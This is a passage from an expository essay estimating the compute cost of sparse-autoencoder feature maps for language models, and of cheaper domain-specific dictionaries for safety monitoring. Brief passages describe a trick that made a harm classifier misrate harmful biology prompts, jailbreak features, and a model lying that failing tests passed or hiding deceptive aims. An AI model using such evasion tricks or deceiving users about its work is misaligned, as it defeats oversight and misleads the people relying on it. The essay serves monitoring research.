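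Xu and colleagues blamed duplication, and changed the design so that at least two experts process each activation and compete for the same limited number of active features. They also amplified the differences between features within each expert. They report 24% lower reconstruction error and 99% less redundancy than earlier designs of this kind. If that holds on larger models, the main drawback of using experts mostly disappears, but so far the evidence comes from one layer of a very small model.

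Another way to reduce the work is to simplify each feature. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) let each feature use only a few of the numbers in an activation, selected at random before training. For Qwen2.5-3B, each feature used 7 of 2,048 numbers, so the decoder had 293 times fewer weights to learn. The SAE recovered 84% as much of the loss as an ordinary SAE.

This is a lot of compression, but it's a problem for a full map because the individual numbers in the residual stream have no particular meaning, so there's no reason to expect the model's own features to involve only seven of them. An SAE with this restriction can rebuild activations fairly well by combining its features, even if few of them point in the same direction as one of the model's. The revised estimate below therefore leaves out this saving.

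### Training on less text

Using less text would lower the training cost proportionally. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much the text could be cut. They trained four kinds of SAE on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each dictionary with one trained on 500 million.

Most of the training text was unnecessary by the usual measures. For one 16,000-feature dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, loss recovered rose from 97.9% with 5 million tokens to 98.7% with 500 million. Several other scores, including those for automatic labels, didn't consistently improve with more text.

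The result was different for the features themselves. Ghosh and colleagues paired each feature with its closest counterpart in the 500-million-token dictionary, once by encoder weights and once by decoder direction. They counted a pair as a strict match only if both methods chose the same counterpart and both similarities were above 0.7, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

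| Training tokens | Strict matches, Gemma-2-2B | Strict matches, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 1% |
| 25 million | 17% | 9% |
| 50 million | 29% | 18% |

These figures are for BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of TopK that lets the number of active features differ between tokens. An older ReLU design did better, with 28% strict matches on Gemma at 5 million tokens and 47% at 50 million. We shouldn't expect any design to reach 100%, because two SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds also differ in many of their features. But the steady rise means features were still changing long after the reconstruction had stopped improving much.

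Training on much less text is therefore enough for rebuilding activations, but not for listing features. In one loosely matched pair, the feature learned from 5 million tokens had a label about medical terms, while the label for its counterpart from 500 million tokens was about mathematical expressions and code.

This result suggests that the worked cost estimate allows too little text, at about 300 tokens per feature. In the study, dictionaries with 16,000 features got about 300 tokens per feature in the 5-million-token runs, and those with 65,000 got about 380 in the 25-million-token runs. At those ratios, perhaps 2 to 17% of the features had settled. The comparison is rough, because common features would appear far more often in 10 billion tokens than in 5 million. It should hold better for rare features, which are the reason to build a wide map.

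Choosing the text more cleverly might help. Ghosh and colleagues also tried picking activations that were as different from one another as possible, rather than at random. Automatic labels scored higher in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction got worse because this method tends to select unusually large activations. It also didn't reduce the cost of running the model, which is small in the worked bill, because the researchers selected from the full stream of 500 million tokens.

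Some evidence also suggests that SAEs already sacrifice too much accuracy for speed. An ordinary encoder estimates all the feature strengths in one pass, which is fast but imprecise. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) removed the encoder and solved for the best strengths separately for each activation, using repeated small corrections. They tested this on artificial activations built from a known list of directions.

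With 3,072 true directions, a TopK SAE found nearly all of them, with an average similarity of 0.98, but with 12,288 the average similarity fell to 0.18. The slower method recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On real vision and language models, where the true directions are unknown, its dictionaries agreed across random seeds 17.6% better than the average of six SAE designs.

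Every small correction requires multiplying by the whole dictionary again, so a full map made this way would take several times more compute. The ordinary SAE's failure is worrying because it appeared with only 16 times as many directions as numbers in the activation, whereas a billion features in the invented model would be 100,000 times as many as the numbers in its activation.

### Sharing and reusing dictionaries

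A crosscoder lists a feature once rather than once per layer, which mainly saves labelling. If the average feature appears in 50 of the invented model's 100 layers, separate dictionaries would list it 50 times, each time with encoder and decoder weights for one layer. A crosscoder would list it once, with weights for all 100 layers, including the 50 where it doesn't appear. Training would therefore take twice as much compute, but there would be 50 times fewer features to label.

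Sharing a dictionary between models could save more, because developers often release new models and have to map each one. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) trained one shared dictionary for three image models, plus a private one for each. During training, a learned gate set how much of each feature's strength went to the shared dictionary and how much to the private ones.

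The shared part explained 54% of the variance in the models' activations, and adding the private parts raised this to 60%. The shared dictionary also explained about 50% of the variance in CLIP, an image model not used in the training. This suggests that the models have much in common, although the two parts together left 40% of the variance unexplained. It's unclear whether language models would share as much. The features found only in the newest model may matter most to a safety team, and a shared dictionary is least likely to contain them.

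A developer could also keep an old dictionary after changing the model. The most common change is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested a different change, pruning, which sets many of a model's weights to zero to make it cheaper to run. They applied Google DeepMind's published dictionaries to pruned Gemma models without retraining the dictionaries.

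Removing 30% of Gemma 2 2B's weights with the gentler of two pruning methods raised the unexplained share of the variance only from 26.7% to 28.3%, and removing 50% raised it to 37.3%. The cruder method raised it to 36.9% at 30% pruning. Reusing an old dictionary, where it works, saves the entire cost of training a new one. But pruning mostly removes things from a model, whereas fine-tuning can add new behavior. An old dictionary has no direction for a new feature, so the feature would end up unlabeled in the reconstruction error.

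Borobia and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the pruned models and report that rare features survived pruning much better than common ones. That would be good news for a full map, but I'm wary of the finding.

Two SAEs trained on the same unpruned model from different random seeds shared only 1 to 4% of their features, while SAEs for the original and lightly pruned models shared 50 to 80%. If the seeds had also differed in the second comparison, the overlap should have been no higher than in the first, so those SAEs probably started from the same seed. Rare features change little from their starting values during training, so with a shared seed they would match however pruning had changed the model.

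### Cheaper labels

In the worked example, writing and testing one label takes 10¹⁵ operations. An H100 running at a plausible 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 2.5 seconds. At an assumed price of two dollars per GPU-hour, each label would cost about 0.14 cents. Labeling all 3.4 billion features in the invented model's smaller map would therefore cost nearly 5 million dollars, and labeling the 100 billion in its larger map would cost about 140 million.

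The simplest saving is to use a smaller labelling model. One with a tenth of the parameters would cut the cost to about 0.014 cents per feature. It would probably label subtle features less accurately. For example, it might label a set of passages as being about contracts but leave out that each one contains a hidden penalty.

Testing can also be made simpler. In the older method, a model reads a label and predicts which tokens activate the feature. Mudide and colleagues describe a cheaper test that Juang and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI introduced in 2024, which needs one answer per passage instead of one per token. Gemma Scope 2 later used a test of this kind. It is less precise, because a label can pass while being wrong about which words activate the feature.

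Tests on small samples may also fail to detect damage from other savings. When chanind-goodfire scored the labels of 200 features from each of eight dictionaries, the average scores were between 0.86 and 0.89 at every precision. Scores for individual features varied so much that the test couldn't distinguish good settings from bad ones.

Labelling only some of the features would save much more, but the result would be a partial map.

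### The bill after the savings

The worked estimate can include three of these savings. Skipping zeros cuts the operations needed to train dictionaries by a factor of up to six, and using experts cuts them by a factor of about ten at equal reconstruction error. Together the two could save a factor of 60, because after skipping zeros most of the remaining computation is the encoder's pass over the whole dictionary, which experts reduce. A labelling model a tenth of the size saves a factor of ten on labels. The first two columns below keep the amount of text at 10 billion tokens, and the last uses the 90 billion that OpenAI's measurements suggest for a billion features.

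| Operations needed | 34 million features per layer | 1 billion features per layer | 1 billion, with more text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10²² |
| Training dictionaries | 7 × 10²² | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Labelling | 3.4 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Total, compared with training the model | 0.05 times | 1.3 times | 3.1 times |
| Total before the savings | 0.8 times | 24 times | 130 times |

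The optimists seem to be right about a map as wide as Sonnet's at every layer. It would take about 5% as much compute as training the model, which a developer could provide if it thought the map was useful. Even if experts saved no compute, as the less favorable test suggests, the total would be only about 11%.

The billion-feature map still takes more compute than the model did. Labelling now takes the largest share of that compute, as long as the text stays at 10 billion tokens. If the text grows with the dictionary, training takes the largest share again.

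Developers could reduce the compute for labelling further by labelling each feature once and copying the label to the other layers where the feature appears. They could find those copies by comparing every feature with every feature in the next layer, which would take about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for the whole model, a fifth of the compute needed to label every layer separately. If the average feature appeared in 50 layers, the labelling itself would then take about a fiftieth as much compute as before, far less than the comparisons. This only works for features whose direction stays about the same from layer to layer.

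The factor of 60 is the least well-supported number in the revised cost estimate. It depends on a result from one layer of GPT-2 small carrying over to a model with about a thousand times as many parameters, and on the savings not interfering with one another. It is also based only on reconstruction error, which can level off long before the features stop changing.

Even if the factor is right, a saving of 60 times allows a dictionary only about 8 times as wide when text has to grow in proportion to width. Under OpenAI's rule, where text grows more slowly than width, it allows one about 12 times as wide. By the frequency rule from Sonnet, the map would then reach concepts about 8 to 12 times as rare as before. Reaching concepts another ten times rarer would require a further saving of 45 to 100 times.

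## Training a dictionary only on the subject of concern

Feature maps have to be wide because most concepts are rare in the text used to train their dictionaries. But developers can choose that text. A safety team mostly cares about a few subjects, such as biological weapons, hacking or deception, and could train a small dictionary on text about each one without mapping unrelated subjects such as the streets of London.

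Suppose a concept appears once in a billion tokens of web text, but once in 100,000 tokens of text about its subject. By the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary trained on web text needs about a billion live features for an even chance of including the concept. A dictionary trained only on the subject needs about 100,000, so it could be 10,000 times narrower.

A dictionary trained only on the subject of concern can also learn from 10,000 times less text. At 300 tokens per feature, it needs 30 million tokens rather than 300 billion, and the compute for training falls by a factor of 100 million. For the invented frontier model, training dictionaries of this size at every layer would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a thousandth of a percent of what training the model took. Labelling their 10 million features would take about 10²² operations, or 0.1% of the model's training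 compute. There may also be enough text on the subject. If the concept never appears outside its subject, text on the subject makes up one part in 10,000 of the web, and the model's 15 trillion training tokens would include about 1.5 billion tokens of it.

The factor of 10,000 is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. The frequency rule comes from counting the names of things like cities in general text, but a concept like hiding one's motives has no fixed wording, so its frequency is hard to measure. Specialist text also repeats a smaller set of ideas, and a dictionary with spare capacity may split those into narrower variants instead of learning rarer ideas. Grammar and punctuation are as common in a biology textbook as anywhere else. The features for them take up little of a dictionary of 12 million features, but they could fill much of a dictionary with a few thousand.

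### Four recipes

The simplest method is to fine-tune an existing general SAE. The developer runs the model on text about the subject, collects the activations, and continues training all the SAE's weights on them with the usual loss. The dictionary keeps its width, so it can gain a new feature only by changing an old one.

A developer can also train a small SAE from scratch on the subject text, without using the general SAE. This takes little compute, and none of the features are left over from other subjects. But the small SAE has to relearn grammar and other common patterns before it can reconstruct the activations well.

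The residual recipe avoids that repetition. The developer freezes the general SAE, runs it on the subject text, and subtracts each reconstruction from the true activation. The developer then trains a small second SAE to predict the remainder from the original activation. To use the two together, the developer adds their reconstructions. In the earlier example with three numbers, the dictionary without a French feature left an error of (3, 4, 1). A second SAE with only the French direction and the same bias would add (2.4, 3.2, 0), which cuts the error to (0.6, 0.8, 1), the same error the dictionary would have left if it had included the French feature.

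The last recipe changes only the training data. The developer mixes subject text into the ordinary text, at a much higher share than it has on the web, and trains a normal SAE on the mixture. If a tenth of the mixture is about the subject, the concept in the example appears once in a million tokens. By the frequency rule, the dictionary needs about a million live features, which is ten times as many as one trained on the subject alone but a thousand times fewer than one trained on web text. It also covers everything else almost as well as before.

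### The comparison on Gemma 2B

In 2024, one researcher compared the first three of these recipes on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. The activations came from the residual stream at layer 12. The general SAE had about 33,000 features, or 16 for each number in an activation, and the two small SAEs had about 4,000 each, or 2 for each number. The subject texts were collections of textbooks on subjects such as high-school biology or college mathematics, with 1 to 10 million tokens per subject.

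The first test replaced the model's activations with each reconstruction and measured what fraction of the general SAE's damage the new dictionary repaired. At the same number of active features, fine-tuning and training from scratch did slightly better than the residual recipe, and fine-tuning would be the choice on this score alone.

The residual recipe did better when judged by its features. Fine-tuning barely changed the general SAE's features, especially on the encoder side, and they were active on web text as often as before. The passages that activated each feature most strongly were also the same, so a labelling model would have given it the same label. Fine-tuning on physics textbooks improved the reconstruction by adjusting all the general features a little, without adding any about physics. The residual SAE's features were less similar to the general ones, and were typically active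 on web text much less often than those from either other recipe.

Two people then rated random features from the two college mathematics SAEs, 100 from the residual SAE and 100 from the one trained from scratch, without knowing which SAE each feature came from. They described each feature from the passages that activated it most and scored the descriptions from 0 (unrelated to mathematics) to 2 (strongly associated with it). The residual features scored higher on average, and biology gave a similar result. Across the two subjects, the raters also marked 22 of 200 residual features as particularly nice, compared with 7 of 200 from the SAEs trained from scratch. The 22 included features for the base case of a proof by induction and for natural selection changing how common a gene is. Another, for associativity, was never active on the sample of web text, so a general SAE would have had little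 chance of learning it from such text.

A gap of 22 to 7 would rarely arise by chance, but the raters picked these features by personal taste and mostly for fun. The comparison was also uneven, because the residual SAE could rely on a general dictionary of 33,000 features for grammar, while the one trained from scratch had to cover everything with 4,000. The researcher tested one model and a few subjects, and called the claims tentative. Textbooks are also much easier to collect than text on bioweapons or hacking. The researcher expected the results to carry over to such subjects but did not test any.

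### Finding the text and weighting the rare cases

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried to improve fine-tuning by choosing the text more carefully and changing the loss. They call the result a Specialized SAE, but the Gemma 2B comparison uses the same name for the residual recipe.

"Decoding Dark Matter" starts from a small sample of text on the subject and searches a large general collection for similar passages. For physics, the search expanded a sample of 9,200 tokens to 13.9 million tokens of web text. The paper compares keyword search with dense retrieval, in which a neural network turns each passage into a vector and the search picks passages whose vectors are close to those of the sample. It also tries reordering the results according to whether a training step on a passage would lower the SAE's loss on the sample.

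Dense retrieval beat keyword search, most clearly on physics questions written in a different format from the sample. Reordering helped only a little. All these methods beat further training on ordinary web text. Training repeatedly on the sample improved results on similar text but made them worse on the other format, probably because the SAE was learning the sample's style as well as its subject.

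The change to the loss addresses a different problem. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a batch of examples, so common concepts dominate even within a subject. Muhamed and colleagues instead minimised a tilted loss,

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,tL_i}\right)$$

where *L*ᵢ is the SAE's usual loss on example *i*, *N* is the number of examples in the batch and *t* is the tilt. When *t* is close to zero, this is the average loss. As *t* grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, but the tilted loss is about 3.7 at *t* = 1 and 4.9 at *t* = 10. At *t* = 1, the hard example gets about 95% of the weight in the next training step, compared with 25% under the average.

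On a tiny language model with a dictionary of 64 features, tilting lowered the largest errors and the errors on rare tokens, but slightly raised the average error. In the physics experiment, which used the same model and layer as the Gemma 2B comparison, tilted dictionaries had features for a larger share of the rare tokens. Their automatic labels were also better at predicting which passages would activate a feature. Without the tilt, the labels were no better than those of an SAE that had continued training on web text, which fits the earlier finding that plain fine-tuning adds few new features.

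Muhamed and colleagues attribute the better label scores to broader features, which combine several concepts and are easier to describe, so the scores don't necessarily mean that each rare concept has its own feature. They also say that tilting improves detection but makes control less precise. A large loss can also come from something other than a rare concept, such as the large activation on the first token of a text, and a steep tilt could focus training on tokens like that.

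The best-known result in *Decoding Dark Matter* concerns a classifier meant to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. The researchers deleted the features that did most to reveal gender, then measured accuracy on the group the classifier got right least often, out of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Before any deletion, that accuracy was 24%.

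| Dictionary used to find gender features | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 features | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized, 32,768 features | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 features | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized, starting from the cut version | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The Specialized SAE gained 12.5 points over the general one, but only half a point after the researchers retrained the classifier. The bottom two rows are more encouraging. There, the general dictionary lacked many features, and specializing it added about 30 points with or without retraining. A frontier model's general dictionary is probably also missing many features, so this comparison may be more relevant. But cutting a trained dictionary to an eighth of its size is an artificial way to damage it, and some of the recovery may come from extra training of any kind. The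 researchers also chose which features to delete by measuring their effect on a balanced set with known genders, and a safety team looking for an unknown problem would have no such set.

### Dictionaries for medicine, chemistry and diplomacy

More recently, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) used far more text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, they trained SAEs from scratch on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. The SAEs covered layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models and had 16,000 to about a million features. On medical text, they explained 15 to 20% more of the variance than Google DeepMind's general Gemma Scope dictionaries with a similar number of active features. The medical SAEs' features included infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the inner ear, while examples from the general dictionary included the word "often" and forms of the verb "get".

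A linear function of the activation could also predict much of the general dictionaries' reconstruction error, which suggests that these dictionaries had missed directions an SAE could in principle have learned. The medical dictionaries left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable.

The evidence from O'Neill and colleagues, who work at the company Parsed, doesn't establish their conclusion that an SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature its domain requires. About 94% of the examples came from a single collection of medical entrance exam questions, which leaves out most of what doctors write. It's unsurprising that an SAE trained on medical text rebuilds medical text better than a general one does. And medical features could still be changing after 50 million tokens, as Ghosh and colleagues found for general text, even if the reconstruction had stopped improving.

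Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of the residual recipe in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. They added 1,024 features to a general SAE for one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, using a billion tokens for each new domain, and compared this with fine-tuning the whole SAE on the same text.

| Variance explained | Chemistry | Russian | UN debates | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
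| General SAE | 57% | 46% | 69% | 72% |
| With 1,024 residual features | 72% | 73% | 77% | 72% |
| Fully fine-tuned | 84% | 83% | 85% | 45 to 52% |

Full fine-tuning fits each subject best, but the SAE loses much of what it had learned from general text. The loss was much greater than in the Gemma 2B comparison, where fine-tuning barely changed the features. This may be because the subjects in the Gemma comparison had at most 10 million tokens of text.

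The residual features lost some accuracy in the domain and almost none elsewhere. They also seemed to be new, since the existing features closest to one about hydrogen chemistry concerned personal relationships, uses of compounds and synthetic processes. All three sets of new features could work at once with little loss, so a developer could keep a general dictionary and add a small module for each subject of concern. Adding 1,024 ordinary new features to the frozen SAE worked about as well, although more features were active per token. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from freezing the old features, and a smaller part from training on the error.

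Few dangerous subjects have 100 million tokens of relevant text, which is a problem for safety work. Koriagin and colleagues found that residual SAEs trained on fewer tokens than that could reduce the variance explained on general text by as much as 31%, because their half-learned features activated where they shouldn't.

Compute is less of a problem, as long as the general dictionary already exists. In the hypothetical frontier model, training 1,024 new features at every layer on a billion tokens takes about 10¹⁹ operations. Running a general dictionary of 34 million features per layer on the same text takes about 7 × 10²², more than 5,000 times as many. That is still under 1% of the operations used to train the model.

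### Dictionaries for safety subjects

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an early attempt to use the mixing recipe on bioweapons. The company wanted features specific to that subject in Claude 3 Sonnet, but found few in its dictionary of 34 million features. The most relevant ones covered resources for making dangerous or illegal things more broadly, such as bombs and recreational drugs. The researchers then added synthetic text about bioweapons to the training mixture. In the new dictionary, the feature most useful for recognising harmful biology prompts was about modifying pathogens, and another important one was about how viral particles spread.

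This is direct evidence that more text on a subject can produce features that a very wide general dictionary lacks. But Anthropic presented the work as preliminary and gave examples rather than a count, so it isn't clear how many new features appeared or what fraction of the model's knowledge of the subject they cover.

In a follow-up, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested whether the features were useful by training classifiers on synthetic examples to separate harmful from harmless biology prompts. Dictionaries trained with extra biology text improved the results on every test set except the one written by people. The exception matters because the human-written prompts are probably the closest to what a deployed model would receive. With only one such set, it's hard to know whether the synthetic text caused this or the set was unusual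 in some other way.

The synthetic text had a serious flaw. Requests for academic formatting, such as a 2,000-word answer with references, appeared mostly in the harmless examples, so a feature for that formatting counted strongly toward a verdict of harmless. The researchers added three such requests to each of 300 harmful prompts, making 900 in all, and the classifier then rated almost all of them harmless. The same trick worked on a classifier that read the raw activations, so the flaw came from the data rather than the dictionary. The features made the flaw easier to find, since an attack based on the most important raw activations was far less effective.

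The features also appeared to hold up in unfamiliar formats. On prompts translated into other languages or encoded as strings of characters, a classifier using a dictionary trained on text that was 90% biology scored 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one using raw activations. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

Kissane and colleagues found in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* that training SAEs on chats also helped with refusals on a small Qwen model. Detecting harmful intent in prompts designed to get around a model's safety training was harder. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned their SAEs on chats for this task, which helped but closed only about half of the gap to a simple probe trained on the activations.

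In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary on safety text to study reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Because safety examples are scarce, they first trained an SAE with 16,384 features on 100 million tokens of general text, then fine-tuned it on pairs of answers in which one was safer than the other. They found 32 features related to safety, including one for content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory themes.

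The researchers tested these features by using them to pick out the pairs that mattered most for safety. Reversing the preferred answer in a small number of those pairs made a newly trained reward model much less safe, with little effect on its scores for ordinary chat. So the features track something important in the data. But the main comparisons were with choosing pairs at random or by the reward model's own scores, which gives little evidence about whether training on safety text produced features that a general dictionary would have missed. The feature for harmful content is also so broad that a general dictionary might well have one like it.

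### What the chosen text leaves out

A dictionary trained on a narrow subject still learns mostly what is common within it. *ConceptGuard* (2025) describes an SAE trained to find the concepts behind jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to break its rules. Of the 134 features with a clear meaning, 131 responded strongly to prompts about illegal and dangerous activities. *ConceptGuard* attributes this to that category having far more labelled prompts than the others. By the frequency rule, a dictionary would still need about a million live features to capture a jailbreak technique that appears once in a million tokens of jailbreak text.

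Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, point out that the same abstract feature can take different forms in different settings. They studied a model's ability to recognise whether a question has an answer. That ability could take a different form in a mathematics problem than in a question about a news article. An SAE trained on only one of these settings might learn a feature that works only there.

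False alarms are another risk. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is about building a weapon, and a feature is active in all of those conversations and in 0.1% of harmless ones. A monitor using that feature would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. If the feature were active in only 0.001% of harmless conversations, it would raise about one. A developer couldn't tell these two features apart using only text about weapons, because it contains too few ordinary conversations, so they would also have to run the finished dictionary on a large sample of general text. This takes little compute compared with training a full map.

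Deception is probably the hardest subject to collect text for. Novels and essays about lying are easy to find, and a dictionary trained on them would probably have good features for the lies that characters tell. But a model might deceive its own user by reporting that a program passed its tests when it had failed them. That conversation would be about code, so a search for text about lying would probably miss it. The model may use the same internal feature for both kinds of lie, but the developer can't assume that.

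The developer could train the dictionary on transcripts in which a model is known to have deceived someone, but there may be very few of them. The developer could also instruct a model to deceive and record its activations, which would provide as much text as needed. But the dictionary might then learn features for following an instruction to lie, and those features might not activate when a model lies without being told to.

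## Analysing only a selected part of a dictionary

A developer who already has a dictionary doesn't have to label all of it. Someone investigating bioweapons needs labels for the features related to bioweapons, but not for the features that represent London boroughs. A general dictionary is also more flexible than a small one trained on chosen text, because a developer with a new concern can label another part of it without training a new dictionary.

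Suppose the developer of the invented frontier model has a dictionary of 34 million features for one layer, finds one feature about bioweapons, and labels the 10,000 features with the closest directions. Comparing the bioweapons feature's direction with all the others takes less than a thousandth of the compute needed to label a single feature.

| Operations for one layer | Label every feature | Label 10,000 neighbours |
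|---|---|---|
| Training the dictionary | 4.1 × 10²² | 4.1 × 10²² |
| Finding the neighbours | None | 7 × 10¹¹ |
| Labelling | 3.4 × 10²² | 1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Total | 7.5 × 10²² | 4.1 × 10²² |

At 0.14 cents per label, the 10,000 labels cost $14, while labelling the whole dictionary would cost about $47,000. The saving in human time is more important. One person reading a label every ten seconds without a break would need 28 hours for 10,000 labels and almost 11 years for all 34 million.

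The total compute falls by less than half, because the developer still has to train the whole dictionary. If the training and labelling methods that use less compute work as well as hoped, training takes a smaller share of the total, and labelling only the neighbours cuts the total by a factor of about six. But selection can't recover a concept the dictionary never learned. It also depends on knowing which features matter before reading their labels. Researchers have tried to work this out from a feature's closeness to a known concept, its effect on a particular answer, or its change between two versions of a model.

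### Features close to a concept

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two features and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\| \, \|\mathbf{d}_j\|}$$

A feature's neighbourhood by direction is the set of features with the highest similarity to it. In the earlier example with five directions, the French feature, (0.6, 0.8, 0), has a similarity of 0.48 with feature 5, (0, 0.6, −0.8), and 0 with the city feature, which is at right angles to it.

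Templeton and colleagues explored several neighbourhoods in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries and found that nearby features consistently had related meanings. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco, were close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were somewhat further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. The neighbourhood of an immunology feature had separate clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines. It also had a cluster for legal and social immunity, well apart from the medical ones.

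These examples suggest that a researcher who has found one relevant feature can find many others by looking for similar directions. They don't show what share of the relevant features the neighbourhood contains, or how large it should be. Every feature has 10,000 nearest neighbours, even if most are unrelated to it. If the 34 million directions in the invented model were random, the 10,000th closest to any given feature would have a similarity of about 0.03, and the closest about 0.05. Real directions aren't random, so these figures are only a rough lower bound, but a neighbour with a similarity of 0.03 probably isn't worth labelling. It may be better to label features in order of their similarity to the starting feature and stop when the labels no longer concern the subject.

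A neighbourhood can also consist of features that are active together. One way to measure this is to divide the number of tokens on which both features are active by the number on which at least one is. If both are active on 600 tokens and at least one is active on 1,200, the score is 0.5. Computing this score requires running the model and dictionary on a lot of text, whereas feature directions can be read from the decoder weights.

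Templeton and colleagues used a simpler version. They looked for features that were active on every prompt in a set about some concept, and often removed those that were also active on a second set without the concept, because the most active features on a prompt tend to reflect its punctuation or wording. For instance, they asked Sonnet questions about itself and removed features that were also active on a similar question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for robots, destructive AI, consciousness, emotions and ghosts. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into this, since a model could use a feature for emotions when it tells a user that it has none.

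Features that are active together are often not the ones with similar directions. On the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active features included one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for the names of particular bridges. The Alcatraz feature is close in direction to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but there's no reason for it to be active on that phrase. For a safety team, joint activity is better for finding everything involved in one situation, and direction is better for finding similar concepts that appear in other situations.

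*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) groups features by the similarity of their labels instead. Marcílio-Jr and Eler labelled all 36,864 features in a dictionary for SmolLM2, a small open model, and built a map that users can explore from broad clusters down to single features. The map saves people time and can help them notice rare concepts they weren't looking for. It doesn't reduce the amount of labelling, because every feature on the map needs a label first.

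### Selecting safety features with Safe-SAIL

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used joint activity to choose an SAE and to decide which of its features to label. They worked with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, and with SAEs trained on text about pornography, politics, violence and terror. For the test, they collected 10,000 queries on these subjects and had a language model rewrite each one without the sensitive concept. In one pair, "revealing" clothes became "modest attire" and the rest of the description stayed the same.

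For each feature, they counted how often it was active on the original query but not on the rewritten one. They then scored each SAE by how many of its features did this in more than 25% of the pairs. The score doesn't require labels, so a developer can compare many SAEs and label features from only the best one. The table gives results for five SAEs with 20,480 features each, all trained on the output of the same MLP.

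| Features active per token | Reconstruction error | Features above 25% | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |

The SAE with the lowest reconstruction error had no usable safety features. With 2,000 features active on every token, almost a tenth of the dictionary, hardly any were specific to a sensitive concept. A developer who chose an SAE by reconstruction error alone would have picked the worst one for this purpose.

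The score put these five SAEs in the right order, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because both the score and the final count reward features that separate original queries from rewritten ones. Weng and colleagues counted a feature as a safety feature if at least about 75% of the queries that activated it contained the concept, and if it was active on more than 20% of the queries containing the concept. A sixth SAE, trained on the residual stream, scored slightly lower than the first one in the table but yielded 505 safety features, while the first yielded 366.

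The best SAE's 1,160 safety features made up about 6% of its dictionary, so labelling only these would need about 18 times fewer labels. Weng and colleagues also reduced the work of testing labels by dividing each query into eight segments and having a model predict only whether the feature was active in each, rather than its response to every token. The model generated about 55% fewer tokens, and the scores correlated at 0.8 with those from the token-by-token test. *Safe-SAIL* presents this as a 55% cut in the cost of interpretation, but it applies to testing the labels and not to writing them.

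Weng and colleagues released labels for 1,758 features across the model's layers. When the model refused an English request about selling a child for sex, features for sexual exploitation were active. When the same request was in Hindi, those features were weak or inactive, and the model gave a harmful answer. This is one case, and they describe most of their evidence as correlational, but a small labelled set was enough to suggest where the process went wrong.

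The set also failed to account for one of the model's confident classifications. Weng and colleagues asked the model about the purpose of 20 pornographic websites and found three features that tracked whether it recognised them. The model also confidently classified OnlyFans as an adult site, but all three features were barely active. It may have used features that the team hadn't identified, or it may associate the site with explicit content only weakly, and the labels alone aren't enough to determine which.

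The 1,758 features also don't cover privacy leaks, self-replication or deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to hide different aims. Extending the method to privacy should be fairly easy, because a language model can remove private details from a query and keep the rest. It's much harder to write a pair of prompts that differ only in whether the model is secretly pursuing another aim, because that difference is in the model, not the text.

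### Features that affect a particular answer

A researcher can start from something the model did, rather than from a concept, and look for the features that caused it. The direct way is ablation, setting a feature to zero and running the model again. Testing thousands of active features this way takes thousands of runs.

Attribution estimates all the effects at once. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The correct answer is Sacramento, and Albany was the next most likely capital. They measured how much each feature contributed to the gap between the two:

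$$A_i = f_i \, \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}} - \ell_{\text{Albany}})$$

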